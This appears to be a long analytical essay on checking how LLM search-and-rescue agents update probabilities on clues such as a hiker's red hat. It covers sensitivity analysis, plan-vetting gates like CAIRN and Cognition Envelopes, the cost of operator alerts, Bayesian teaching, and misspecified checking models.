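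A similar map suggests a cause but doesn't prove it, since two small mistakes can produce the same numbers as one large one. The planner can test the suggested cause on copies of the agent. If a copy that sees only one photograph gives the shore a probability of about 0.75, double counting was probably the cause. The planner could also remind other copies that the trail sweep found nothing, or tell them how often strangers' red hats turn up. These tests give better evidence than the agent's own explanation, which may describe reasoning it never did.

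The planner should also ask the agent which facts it used. If a drone has read the hiker's name in the hat and nobody added that fact to the checking model, part of the gap comes from the checking model. Even that fact would justify only 0.85, though, so the agent's update would still be too large.

To find out whether an agent is ignoring a piece of evidence, the planner can calculate one reference with the evidence and one without it. In Ilanyan and Jain's poker experiment, Llama 3.1 70B's beliefs were closer to the reference based only on the cards than to the one that also used the opponent's actions. The difference was only 0.014 on their distance measure, too small to show much by itself. The near-zero correlation between the model's updates and the correct ones is stronger evidence that it failed to use the actions properly.

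### Varying the contested number

The agent's defenders could object that the checking model's background rate of 0.05 is a guess. To answer them, the planner can treat the rate as an unknown, b, and work out the shore's probability for every value of it:

P(shore) = (0.0625 + 0.25 × b) ÷ (0.0665 + 0.68 × b)

*Sensitivity and robustness analysis in Bayesian networks with the bnmonitor R package* (2021) calls a formula like this, which gives a conclusion as a function of one input, a sensitivity function. The formula gives 0.746 at a rate of 0.05, 0.887 at 0.01, and 0.940 at zero.

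The planner can also start from the agent's answer and solve for the background rate b that would produce it. *Sensitivity Analysis in Bayesian Networks* describes how to find every change to an input that would bring a conclusion to a chosen value. Setting P(shore) to 0.97 gives a b of about −0.005, which can't be a probability. This objection therefore fails, because no background rate alone can justify the agent's answer.

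The objection was still worth checking, because small changes in small probabilities can have large effects. In an example in *When do Numbers Really Matter?* (2011), changing one input from 0.02 to 0.036, or another from 0.01 to 0.0047, changed the probability of the conclusion by 0.15. Lowering the background rate from 0.05 to 0.01 changes the probability of the shore by almost the same amount. The paper proves that a change in one input can't change the odds of a conclusion by a larger factor than it changes the odds of that input. Here the odds of a stranger's hat fall by a factor of 5.2, and the odds of the shore rise by a factor of 2.7.

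Changing several of the model's numbers together could still justify the agent's answer. Even with no background rate, the model gives a 6% probability that the hiker is on the trail, because he may have put down his hat at the lake and walked back. Suppose the background rate is 0.01 and he would never have walked back without his hat. The agent's 0.97 is then correct if a hiker at the shore has at least a 55% chance of leaving his hat there. The planner may find these assumptions hard to believe, but can't rule them out by calculation.

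As before, the background rate would have to be below about 1.8% for the hat to be such strong evidence. The agent therefore updated too much unless, compared with the model's assumptions, red hats are rarer on this shore and hikers at the lake leave theirs behind much more often. The agent, or someone speaking for it, would have to give reasons to believe both.

### When the audit can't decide

If the agent had given the shore a probability of 0.88 instead of 0.97, its implied likelihood ratio would have been 12.6, still about two and a half times the checking model's, and the ratio of steps would have been 1.6. A planner who looked only at these figures might conclude that the agent had overreacted.

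But a background rate of 1.1% would bring the checking model to 0.88 as well. If the 5% was only a guess, 1.1% may be just as plausible, and the planner can't tell whether the agent overreacted or the model gave the hat too little weight.

Flying over the shore on ordinary days could help, but twenty flights may not be enough. The chance of finding no red hats in twenty flights is 36% at a rate of 5% and 80% at a rate of 1.1%, so finding none favours the lower rate only by a factor of about 2. It would take 59 flights without a hat before that result had less than a 5% chance at the higher rate. Finding hats would be more informative, because two or more in twenty flights would happen about 26% of the time at a rate of 5% but only 2% of the time at 1.1%.

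The planner should choose the range for a contested number before seeing the agent's posterior. Otherwise the planner could easily widen the range until a trusted agent passes, or narrow it until a distrusted one fails.

### Why one gap proves little

Even a gap that survives these tests may not reveal how the agent usually reasons. One way to describe a habit is to let the agent give the wrong weight to the evidence, to the prior, or to both:

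log posterior odds = c × log likelihood ratio + d × log prior odds

Under Bayes' rule, c and d are both 1. An agent with c above 1 overreacts to evidence, and one with d below 1 neglects its prior. The hat gives only one equation for c and d, so it can't determine both. An agent would reach 0.97 if it used its prior correctly (d = 1) and had c = 2.5, or if it ignored its prior (d = 0) and had c = 2.1. The planner needs cases with different priors to distinguish these two agents.

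The order of the evidence can also make a single case misleading. Chlon, Rashidi and colleagues argue in *LLMs are Bayesian, in Expectation, not in Realization* (2025) that language models can follow Bayes' rule on average over the possible orders of the evidence without following it for a given order. The agent's 0.97 might be partly due to it reading about the hat last.

With many audits, the planner can start by counting how often the agent moves further than the model and how often it moves less far. If both were equally likely, the agent would move further in at least ten of twelve independent cases only about 2% of the time. This count requires no assumptions about the size of the errors, but it doesn't measure their size.

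Averaging the ratios of the agent's steps to the model's is a poor way to estimate the size of the gap, because a very weak clue can produce a very large ratio. Suppose the agent treats the hat as above, updates correctly on an empty sweep, and gives a faint footprint a likelihood ratio of 1.5 when the model gives it 1.05. The ratios are 2.5, 1 and 8.3, and they average 3.9, even though the footprint barely changed either map. Plotting the agent's steps against the model's and fitting a line through zero gives a slope of 1.7, because the fit gives more weight to clues where the model's step is large.

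The slope still averages two different behaviors, because this agent handles sweeps correctly but overreacts to hats. The planner should also fit a separate slope for each kind of evidence. Kumaran and colleagues found a clear example of this need when they gave Gemma 3 12B advice from another model and told it how accurate that model was. When Gemma couldn't see its first answer, it moved 2.6 times as far as it should have if the advice contradicted that answer, but only 1.1 times as far if the advice agreed. A single average would overstate its reaction to agreement and understate its reaction to contradiction.

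Opposite changes in error can also cancel out, which can make an influence on the model seem harmless overall. In Atwell and colleagues' experiments, adding the user's opinion changed GPT-4o mini's typical error by only about one percentage point overall. But it raised the error by about 10 points where the model had already moved too far, and lowered it by about 10 where the model had moved too little. This is almost a matter of arithmetic, since an upward push helps an estimate that is too low and hurts one that is too high.

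Performance may also change during a long search. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compared models' updates in games with the updates given by Bayes' rule. The models' updates became smaller and less accurate as the games went on. An agent that updates well on the hat on the first morning may hardly update on a glove on the third day, so the planner should compare early and late updates before combining them.

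The planner also needs more than one summary number. Imran and colleagues found that the correlation between actual and expected updates rose from 0.48 in the smallest version of GPT-2 to 0.60 in a larger one, while the slope fell slightly, from 0.35 to 0.33. The larger model distinguished strong evidence from weak more reliably, but its updates were no closer to the expected size.

Finally, a large set of comparisons may contain much less independent evidence than its size suggests. Imran and colleagues' 6,460 cases came from only about 200 pieces of evidence, each used with several pairs of hypotheses and several conversation histories. Similarly, if a planner audits the same agent on four areas, with five repetitions and two orders of evidence, all 40 comparisons still involve the same hat.

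Repeating an audit also repeats the checking model's mistakes. If the planner uses a background rate of 5% for hats, gloves and water bottles, and the true rate is 1% for all of them, an agent that updates correctly will seem to overreact every time. To guard against this, the planner can have different people set the likelihoods for different clues, without seeing the agent's answers, and include clues whose weight somebody has measured. If the agent overreacts to the measured clues too, it is much more likely to be at fault.

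## Acting on a disagreement: gates in drone search

A full audit can take hours, but the drones need orders within minutes of finding a hat, so a search manager needs a fast gate.

CAIRN and Cognition Envelopes, which engineers at the University of Notre Dame published in May and October 2025, both have such gates. The gates check the strategy or plan the agent has chosen, which is easier to observe than its probabilities but doesn't show how sure the agent was.

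### How CAIRN weighs a clue

CAIRN's probability model is a Bayesian network, a set of linked variables with a table of probabilities for each. It covers five search strategies: trails, shelters, waterways, contours of the land, and the region around the last known point. At the start of a mission, the network combines the missing person's profile with the terrain, weather and daylight to give each strategy a probability of being the most likely to lead to the person. Cleland-Huang and colleagues filled in the tables from records of how lost people behave and from their own assumptions.

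When a drone photographs a possible clue, the system first grades the clue's relevance and its own confidence in both what the object is and what the clue means for the search. The language model then picks one of the five strategies and lists tasks for the drones. Further language-model steps check for safety, ethical and legal problems and decide whether the plan needs a person's approval. Unless a person rejects the clue, the program raises the probability of the chosen strategy.

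The size of the increase depends on gamma, the weighted average of the grades. With the weights in the paper's example:

gamma = 0.5 × relevance + 0.25 × confidence in the object + 0.25 × confidence in the interpretation

The program multiplies the chosen strategy's probability by 1 + gamma, leaves the other four unchanged, then divides all five by their new total. This is Bayes' rule with a likelihood ratio of 1 + gamma for the chosen strategy against each of the others. The top grade is worth 0.8, so a clue with top grades throughout multiplies that strategy's odds by 1.8. A clue with the lowest grades throughout still multiplies them by 1.1.

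Cleland-Huang and colleagues give an example of a mission in which region search leads with 0.65 and waterways have 0.12. If the drones then find top-graded clues that all favour waterways, the probabilities change like this:

| Top-graded clues | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterways | 0.12 | 0.197 | 0.306 | 0.443 |
| Region | 0.65 | 0.593 | 0.512 | 0.411 |

It takes three such clues for waterways to overtake region search.

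The gate depends on how evenly the probability is spread across the strategies. If one strategy dominates, as in this example, a drone may continue with it or join it without asking, but needs a person's approval to leave it. If the strategies are almost equally probable, a drone may switch to any strategy whose probability is within a set margin of the highest, as long as it notifies the operator.

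In a simulated search for the girl with the red hat, region search was the leading strategy when a drone spotted the hat by the lake. The sighting raised the probability of the waterways strategy, but not enough for the system to switch automatically, so it alerted an operator, who approved the switch. A drone then found the girl on the shore.

### Whether a factor of 1.8 is enough

In the hiker case, the hat favours the shore over the forest by a factor of 6. That factor would fall to 1.8 only if the background rate were about 31%, meaning that a stranger's red hat, or something that looked like one, turned up on the shore in almost a third of searches. If CAIRN had used a factor of 6 in the example above, a single hat would have put waterways ahead of region search, 0.45 to 0.41.

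There are two reasonable arguments for a smaller factor. One is that CAIRN's hypotheses are strategies, which overlap. A child on a lake shore near the last known point could be found by a region search or a waterways search, so a hat in the lake is only modest evidence against searching the region. But the overlap also makes the probabilities hard to test, because finding a hiker at the shore may not show which of the two strategies should have had the higher probability. The same find would show that a map was right to favour the shore.

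The other argument is that the language model makes mistakes. If it sometimes gives a stranger's hat the top grade, then a top grade is weaker evidence than a hat known to be the girl's. This is true, but CAIRN applies the same limit even if a drone reads her name inside the hat. The limit also gives little protection against counting the same evidence more than once. If three drones photograph the same hat and the system treats the photographs as separate clues, the odds rise by a factor of 5.8, and waterways become the most likely location.

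Empty searches don't have the same limit. Once the drones have covered enough of a strategy's area, for example 60%, CAIRN multiplies that strategy's probability by the share of the area they haven't covered. Finding nothing in 60% of the region lowers region search from 0.65 to 0.43 and raises waterways to 0.197, the same value a top-graded clue would give it. At 90% coverage, the odds of region search fall to a tenth of what they were, and restoring them would take four top-graded clues.

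This rule treats the covered ground as certainly empty. If the drones detect a person four times in five, covering 60% of an area leaves a 52% chance of missing someone in it, not 40%. Below 60%, the rule updates too little, since searching 59% of the area changes nothing.

Cleland-Huang and colleagues set these numbers by hand and say they need more experiments. I would change the design before tuning the numbers: -- 

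let each probability move as far as the evidence warrants, and put the caution in the gate, with a rule that no single clue can redirect the drones without a person's approval. The operator would still confirm the move to the lake, but the probabilities behind later decisions would be more accurate.

The simulations can't show whether the limit helps. Cleland-Huang and colleagues placed the relevant clues along routes the missing person might have taken and scattered the irrelevant ones around them, so a system that followed relevant clues was likely to do well. The researchers have not yet compared CAIRN with a simple grid search.

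### A map for vetting plans

The second system checks places instead of strategies. *Cognition Envelopes for Bounded AI Reasoning in Autonomous UAS Operations* (Alarcón Granadeno, Bernal Russell and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model that captions the photograph of a clue, grades the clue's relevance, lists areas to search and proposes which drones to send. A Cognition Envelope is a separate check on the resulting plan. It includes a limit on time and battery use, but its main part is a probability map.

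The program gives each small cell of the map two values, reachability and affinity. Reachability depends on the effort of walking there from the last known point, given the slope, the ground and any water in the way. Affinity is high near features that attract lost people or guide their movement, such as trails, roads, buildings and shorelines. The cell's probability is proportional to the product of the two values.

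The program then groups cells into search areas and scores each area by dividing its total probability by its number of unsearched cells. A small hut with a 5% probability can therefore score higher than a large forest with 20%. This makes sense for planning because a drone can check the hut much faster.

The gate uses three measures:

- **Percentile rank** is the area's position in the list of scores, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest.
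- **Ratio to the top** is the area's score divided by the highest score on the map.
- **Normalised entropy** measures how evenly the scores are spread, from 0 if one area has everything to 1 if all areas are equal.

If q is an area's share of the total score and K is the number of areas, then:

normalised entropy = −(sum over all areas of q × ln q) ÷ ln K

The gate accepts a plan if both its rank and its ratio reach the thresholds for acceptance. If the plan fails that test but either measure reaches a lower threshold, the gate alerts an operator. Otherwise it rejects the plan. All the thresholds become looser as the entropy rises:

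threshold = strict value + entropy × (loose value − strict value)

The rank and the ratio detect different problems. When the map is nearly flat, a low-ranked area can be almost as good as the best one, but even the second-ranked area can be a very poor choice when the map has one sharp peak.

### The gate applied to the hiker

With only four areas, the rank adds little, but the other two measures are easy to calculate. If the areas are equally large, the checking model's maps give these ratios to the top:

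| | Trail | Shore | Forest | Ridge | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the hat | 0.32 | 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| After the hat | 0.11 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.60 |

The paper gives no threshold values, so this example assumes that the ratio needed for acceptance ranges from 0.8 (strict) to 0.4 (loose), and the ratio needed for an alert from 0.4 to 0.1. Before the hat, these ranges give thresholds of 0.43 for acceptance and 0.13 for an alert. The gate would accept a search of the shore or the forest, and alert the operator about a search of the trail or the ridge. After the hat, the thresholds are 0.56 and 0.22, so the gate would accept only the shore and reject the other three.

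The agent that gave the shore 0.97 after the hat would pass, because it also wants to search the shore. Its overconfidence starts to matter only when the sweeps come back empty. Suppose each sweep of the shore has a probability of detection of 0.8 and the sweeps are independent:

| | Checking model: shore | Checking model: forest | Agent: shore |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the hat | 0.746 | 0.124 | 0.97 |
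| After one empty sweep | 0.370 | 0.309 | 0.87 |
| After two empty sweeps | 0.105 | 0.439 | 0.56 |

The checking model would also send a single drone to the shore for the first two sweeps. By the time the agent orders a third, the shore's ratio to the top has fallen to 0.24, and the gate alerts the operator. Checking plans works quite well in this case because the operator is alerted only when the disagreement would waste a sweep, and not while it doesn't change where the drones go.

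With two drones, the gate would respond too late. After one empty sweep, the forest is nearly as likely as the shore on the checking model's map, so a planner would probably send one drone to each. The agent would send both to the shore. A gate that scores each order separately would accept both, because the shore still has the highest score. Comparing the agent's probabilities with the checking model's would have revealed the problem as soon as the agent reacted to the hat.

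The entropy rule loosens the thresholds when the map is uncertain. Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues say this brings in people more often, because plans that the gate would have rejected become alerts. But some plans that would have caused an alert also become acceptable. With the invented thresholds, an area with half the top score would cause an alert after the hat, but would be accepted without one on the flatter map before it.

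Entropy also doesn't measure how likely the map is to be wrong. If the planner leaves out the background rate, the checking model assigns the shore a probability of 0.94, and the entropy falls to 0.16. The gate then applies its strictest thresholds because of that mistake.

### Ten searches and several hundred tests

Three team members who had not worked on the language-model pipeline or the map wrote ten scenarios for testing the system. They based five on news reports of real searches in Illinois, Washington, Colorado, Arkansas and California, and invented a second scenario for each region. Each scenario had seven versions. One had an ordinary relevant clue, another had a distorted image of that clue, and a third had an irrelevant object. Two more changed the state of the drones or the weather, and the last two put the clue far from where the person was last seen. The team ran every version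 at five elapsed times, from 10 to 90 minutes, for 350 tests in total.

The pipeline judged relevance correctly in 57 of 60 cases, identifying 47 of 50 relevant clues and rejecting all ten irrelevant ones. A bird in front of the camera caused one problem, and in another scenario the language model missed the relevance of campfire smoke. Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues conclude that outside checks add little at this stage.

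Ten irrelevant clues are too few to support that conclusion. A model that wrongly accepted 26% of irrelevant objects would have a 5% chance of rejecting all ten. The examples were also fairly easy. One was an old boot in a search for a three-year-old girl. A stranger's red hat would be much harder to reject, because it matches the description.

Real searches would probably also turn up a larger share of irrelevant objects. Suppose nine in ten objects that drones find in a popular park belong to other people. If the model recognises 94% of relevant clues and wrongly accepts 26% of irrelevant ones, only 29% of the objects it calls relevant would be related to the missing person. The true error rate may be far lower than 26%, but the test can't show that.

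The next test measured how the gate handled plans based on clues the pipeline had called relevant. With the map left as it was before the clue, the results were:

| Position of the clue | Accepted | Alert | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the expected area | 53% | 43% | 5% |
| Remote | 26% | 30% | 44% |

The paper reports 360 tests for this part, 240 with nearby clues and 120 with remote ones, although the design allows for only 350, including those with irrelevant clues. The reported numbers would fit six versions of each scenario at six elapsed times, but the paper lists only five. The discrepancy is too small to affect the general pattern.

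The gate clearly responds to distance, time and barriers such as rivers. It is harder to tell whether it responds correctly, because the scenarios have no hidden person whose location could show which plans were good. If a girl's mittens turn up farther away than she could have walked, they may belong to another child, in which case rejecting the plan is right. But they could be hers if she got a lift or someone gave the wrong time for the last sighting, and rejecting the plan would then keep the drones away from her. When a matching clue contradicts the map, it seems better to ask a person than to reject the plan outright.

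### Sharing the judgment of the clue

Those results come from a map that had not been updated with the clue. In normal use, the system first updates the map with any clue the language model rates relevant enough. Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues found that this update raised approvals for both nearby and remote clues.

They see the higher approval rate as a possible route to more autonomy. Updating the map on a real clue, such as the hiker's hat, is right, because the map would otherwise be out of date. But the update depends on the same judgment of relevance that led to the plan, so the approval is weaker evidence that the plan is good.

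Suppose a drone finds a glove on the ridge after the trail sweep finds nothing. Before the map is updated for the glove, the ridge's probability is 0.147, which is 0.40 times that of the most probable area, so a plan to search it would cause an alert. The language model decides that the glove is the hiker's, and the program updates the map with a likelihood ratio of 6 for the ridge against every other area. The ridge's probability rises to 0.51, and the gate accepts the plan. If the glove belongs to someone else, the language model's mistake has led to a bad plan and prevented the alert that might have stopped it.

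The planner can reduce this problem by scoring each plan on both the updated map and the map from before the clue. If both maps support the plan, it doesn't depend much on the clue. If only the updated map does, the operator should look at the clue. "Is this his glove?" is a better question for a person than "Should we search the ridge?", because the hiker's family can often answer it from a photograph.

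The checking model can also treat the language model's grade as uncertain evidence. In the tests, the language model called 94% of relevant clues relevant. If it also calls 26% of irrelevant clues relevant, a grade of "relevant" multiplies the odds that a clue is relevant by only 3.6. A checking model that used this figure would change the map less than one that treated the grade as fact. Getting a better figure would require testing the language model on many more objects that belong to other people, including some that match the missing person's description.

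### The price of an alert

Alternatively, the drones could wait for an operator to explicitly confirm every plan, as in *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (2025). In that framework, the reason for rejecting a plan becomes a constraint on the next one. A tired operator can still approve a bad plan, so the paper overstates the benefit when it claims that confirmation entirely removes the risk of language-model errors during execution. Waiting for approval also delays good plans.

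Whether to ask depends on the costs. Asking saves time on average if:

chance the plan is bad × chance the operator notices × time a bad plan wastes > time it takes to ask

If asking the operator takes 3 minutes, a bad plan wastes 40 minutes, and the operator always notices a bad plan, asking saves time on average whenever the chance of a bad plan is above 7.5%. If the operator notices only 60% of bad plans, the threshold rises to 12.5%.

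Rejecting a plan without asking needs a much stronger reason. Suppose wrongly blocking a good plan delays the rescue by an hour, and the operator is reliable. Taking 3 minutes to ask the operator is then better unless the chance that the plan is good is below 5%, so a gate should rarely reject a plan outright while a person is available. Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues write in their conclusion that plans outside the model's expectations go to a person. If so, the rejections in their system may work more like urgent alerts.

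More alerts also take more of the operator's time. If the drones produce 20 plans an hour and 43% cause an alert, as with the nearby clues, an operator who spends 3 minutes on each alert is busy for 26 minutes of every hour. Most of those alerts may be false. Suppose one plan in ten is bad, and the gate flags 90% of the bad plans and 40% of the good ones. Then 45% of plans cause an alert, and four in five alerts concern a good plan. An operator who gets mostly false alerts all day may start approving plans without checking them.

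Alerts can also distract the operator from the rest of the search. Merritt, Jarabo-Peñas and colleagues (2026), drawing on work with emergency services in Denmark and Spain, warn in *Agentic AI for Safety-critical Multi-drone Systems* that strong alerts can improve short-term performance but narrow the operator's attention, making it harder to keep an overview. They still want people to approve drone movements, and argue that tests should measure the operator's awareness of the whole situation as well as task success.

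Sometimes a drone can settle the doubt with less effort than a person could. CAIRN weighs the resources needed for a closer look against its likely value. In the simulated search, a drone took a ten-minute detour to inspect a red object in a tree, which turned out to be irrelevant. A detour like that uses far fewer resources than sending the whole swarm to the wrong place.

To choose thresholds well, researchers would need to know how often accepted, queried and rejected plans lead to the missing person, and how quickly. Neither Notre Dame test measures this. Researchers could hide a simulated person in each scenario and compare how long the search takes with the gate, without it, and with a person approving every plan. *A Joint LLM and Optimization Agent Solution for Drone Scheduling* scored simulated searches by the number of victims found, and a language model outperformed a Bayesian search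 that had no access to the clues.

### Training on the checking model's answers

Developers can also train an agent to make better updates instead of blocking its bad ones. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, trained models this way on the flight recommendation task that Tsvilodub and colleagues later studied. In each of five rounds, a model recommended one of three flights to a simulated user and then learned which one the user preferred. An ideal Bayesian assistant started by treating 624 possible sets of user preferences as equally likely and updated their probabilities after each of the user's choices.

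The table compares training on the assistant's recommendations, including its early wrong guesses, with training on the users' true choices. It shows how often each model picked the right flight after five rounds. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time, and the Bayesian assistant was right 81% of the time.

| | No extra training | Trained on true choices | Trained on the assistant's answers |
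|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

Training on the assistant's guesses worked better than training on the correct answers, probably because the guesses show how much a person could reasonably conclude from the evidence so far. Training only on flights also raised Gemma's accuracy on other tasks, from 37% to 66% for hotels and from 54% to 73% for shopping with real products. The models were small ones from 2024, and Qiu and colleagues leave open whether models that reason at length would benefit as much.

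A search team could train an agent on the hiker model's answers in the same way, but the model would then be less useful for checking the agent. Suppose the agent and the hiker model each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. They agree 68% of the time, and when they agree they are right 94% of the time. If the agent instead learns to copy the hiker model perfectly, they always agree but are right only 80% of the time. If the hiker model's background rate for hats is wrong, the agent learns the same error, and comparing the two can't reveal it.

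The trained models agreed with the Bayesian assistant about 80% of the time. The disagreements could show where the training had failed, but many were probably over options the assistant rated almost equally. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that the trained copy of Gemma disagreed with the assistant more often when the assistant had no clear favourite. When the copy chose wrongly, it gave the assistant's second choice an average probability of 52% and its last choice only 17%.

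Two models can agree on a recommendation and still disagree on the probabilities. The trained models put more probability on the chosen flight than the assistant did. An agent trained on search orders could likewise learn to send drones to the right area while assigning far too high a probability to the hiker being there.

A disagreement after training may also mean that the agent has improved on its teacher. When Qiu and colleagues tested the models on the choices of 500 real people, those trained on the assistant's answers did better than the assistant. The assistant assumed people always choose according to fixed preferences, but the participants sometimes chose flights that contradicted the preferences they had stated. An auditor that scored the models by their agreement with the assistant would have marked some of their correct predictions as errors.

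A search team can keep more of the audit's value by separating training from checking. It could train the agent on invented searches with many maps, detection probabilities and background rates, so that the agent learns how to update without learning the numbers for a particular lake. A different group could then build the checking model for the real search and keep that model's answers out of the training data.

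## When the checking model is wrong

A checking model built by a separate group won't share the agent's errors, but it can have its own. The hiker model contains more than a dozen numbers that somebody chose by judgment, and it assumes he is in one of four areas. A model is misspecified if its assumptions leave out or misdescribe the truth, and every hand-built model is misspecified to some degree. Some of the resulting errors shrink as evidence comes in, while others grow.

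### Errors that fade and errors that grow

Wrong scenario weights usually do the least lasting damage. Suppose the planner gave 0.5 to "hurt or delayed on his route" and 0.3 to "lost his way", when the right weights were 0.2 and 0.6. With the right weights, the forest would have started at 0.40 and the trail at 0.22, so the planner searched the wrong area first. But after the empty trail sweep and the hat, the shore has a probability of 0.746 on the planner's map and 0.686 on the corrected one. Gupta and colleagues found that bad priors in language models faded in much the same way once the models were given enough coin flips. However, a scenario that starts with a weight of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence.

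The error from overestimating the probability of detection compounds with each empty sweep. Suppose a trail sweep has a 50% chance of finding a hiker who is there, but the search model assumes 80%. After one empty sweep, the model puts the probability that the hiker is on the trail at 0.118, when it should be 0.25. After three independent empty sweeps, the model gives 0.005, when the correct figure is 0.077. Checked against this model, an agent that still gave the trail 8% would wrongly appear to have updated too little.

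Treating related evidence as independent also does more harm as evidence accumulates, as it did with the silent beacons of Air France 447. Suppose a drone finds a glove a few metres from the red hat. If the planner gives the glove the same likelihoods as the hat and multiplies again, the probability of the shore rises to 0.931. But things that lie together often belong to one person, so if the hat is a stranger's, the glove probably is too. If the two always came as a pair, the glove would add no information and the probability would stay at 0.746.

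The worst case is when the hiker's true location isn't on the map. If the hiker accepted a lift home, all four areas are wrong. Softening the edges of the map helps a little. In the drone system that Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues built, places too far away to reach on foot in the time available lose weight gradually instead of dropping to zero. This helps when the assumed walking speed is wrong, but does little when the hiker has left by car.

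### Settling on the least bad hypothesis

Suppose the hiker did take the lift, and the drones keep searching all four areas. Each round has a 0.8 probability of detecting a person on the trail, the shore or the ridge, but only 0.5 in the forest, where trees hide people. Every round finds nobody, and the forest's probability rises from 0.12 on the map after the hat to 0.47 after two rounds and 0.93 after five.

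An empty round has a probability of 0.5 if he is in the forest and 0.2 if he is in any other area, so each one multiplies the odds of the forest relative to the shore by 2.5. The model ends up nearly certain that he is in the forest because its searches work worst there, even though nothing has happened in the forest to justify that belief.

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions the posterior becomes confined to a particular set of hypotheses as evidence accumulates, even though none of them is true. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, give conditions under which the posterior concentrates near the hypotheses with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. For the empty rounds, that divergence is 0.69 nats per round for the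 forest and 1.61 for each of the other areas.

Berk also showed that the set can contain several hypotheses and that the posterior need not settle on one of them. Suppose a planner allows only two background rates for red hats, 5% and 20%, and considers them equally likely at first. The true rate is about 11%, which both rates fit almost equally badly. After 400 flights over the shore, there is a better than 60% chance that the planner assigns more than 99% probability to one of them. Which rate it favors depends on chance, and further flights can make it favor the other.

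A planner therefore can't conclude that an agent is wrong just because the checking model is 93% sure of something else. The model's confidence only compares the hypotheses on its list with one another, so it can be high even when all of them are wrong.

### Keeping some probability in reserve

A reserve hypothesis is a share of the probability that the planner sets aside for "the model's assumptions are wrong". If r is the reserve before a search, s is the search's probability of success if the model is right, and a wrong model means that the search was bound to fail, then after an empty search:

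reserve = r ÷ (r + (1 − r) × (1 − s))

With a reserve of 0.05, a search that had a 90% probability of success but finds nothing raises the probability that the model is wrong to 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.095), or 0.34. If the search had a 95% probability of success, the result is 0.51, so one thorough search that finds nothing can make it more likely than not that the model is wrong. A model without a reserve can't show this, because it rescales the probabilities of its areas to add up to 1 after the search.

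The table repeats the search for the hiker who took a lift, with and without a reserve of 0.05 set aside after the hat.

| Empty rounds | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest, no reserve | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Forest, with reserve | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Reserve | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.93 |

The reserve also affects what we can conclude from comparing the agent with the search model. After three empty rounds, an agent that gives the forest 20% and "somewhere else" 70% would look badly wrong compared with the first row, but it agrees with the other two rows.

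The reserve's starting value matters and is hard to choose. If a search with a 90% probability of success finds nothing, a reserve of 0.01 rises only to 0.09, but one of 0.20 rises to 0.71. The planner could base the value on records, such as how often people turned up outside the area planners had been prepared to search. Those records leave out people who were never found, so the value would probably be too low.

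It is also hard to decide how probable a clue should be under the reserve. Empty searches are easy, because searchers looking in the wrong places find nothing. It is less clear how probable a red hat on the shore is if the model is wrong in some unknown way. The four-area model gave the hat a probability of about 0.15. If the planner gives it 0.05 under the reserve, assuming that any hat there would be a stranger's, finding the hat lowers the reserve's probability from 0.05 to 0.017. If the planner uses 0.30 instead, the reserve's probability rises to 0.096. I don't know of a principled way to choose, and a planner might do best to update the reserve only on search results.

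A planner also can't use the reserve to decide where to search next. It rises in the same way whether the hiker is off the map or the drones' detection software has failed, but the first problem calls for a wider search and the second for another search of the same ground. The searchers for MH370 faced the same choice. A planner who can name a particular failure should give it its own entry and keep the reserve for failures they can't name.

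### When breaking Bayes' rule helps

An agent's own probability model can be misspecified too, and then correct arithmetic can hurt. Chen and colleagues studied language models as "information processing rules", which take in a prior and some evidence and put out a posterior. The idea comes from Arnold Zellner, who proved in 1988 that Bayes' rule loses none of the information in the prior and the likelihoods. With his measure of information, the loss from any other update is:

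gap = sum over all hypotheses of q × ln(q ÷ p)

Here q is the posterior the agent states and p is the one that Bayes' rule gives from the agent's own prior and likelihoods. The inconsistent agent in the audit stated 0.97 for the shore when its assumptions supported 0.855, so its gap is about 0.08 nats. The consistent agent's gap is almost zero, even though its assumption that nine in ten hikers leave their hats by lakes is probably false.

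Chen and colleagues compared several ways for a language model to take in evidence. Some produced nearly Bayesian updates, and others seemed to follow a heuristic the model had learned in training. The heuristic updates often did better on the task. Bayesian updating uses all the information it is given, so if a heuristic that wastes some of it does better, something is wrong with that information. Chen and colleagues therefore blamed the models' assumptions about the world.

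In the hiker case, suppose an agent believes that strangers' red hats turn up on the shore 1% of the time, but the true rate is 5%. Updating exactly from its own beliefs would give the shore a probability of 0.887. If the agent instead states 0.75, perhaps because it has learned from many stories of misleading clues, it breaks Bayes' rule but gets almost exactly the right answer.

*Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (2025) examines a generalised form of Bayes' rule that can also represent overreaction, underreaction and neglect of base rates. It shows that in some classical learning problems, a non-Bayesian version does better than the Bayesian one when the learner's model is wrong, even if the learner has no opponent or partner to influence. This can happen because a Bayesian learner draws every conclusion its model implies, including the wrong ones.

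The conclusion about language models is less certain than the result. A model's stated likelihoods may poorly reflect the information it has, in which case its heuristic uses better information than the exact calculation does. The fault would then be in how the likelihoods were elicited rather than in how the model represents the world. Either way, the numbers put into Bayes' rule were bad, so the practical lesson for the person running a check is the same.

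Non-Bayesian updates help only if they happen to offset an error in the assumptions, so a wrong checking model doesn't excuse every incoherent agent. In the tests by Filbry and colleagues, departures from Bayes' rule made beliefs less accurate. On average, an ideal reasoner ended up giving the true hypothesis over 30 percentage points more probability than language models did without reasoning.

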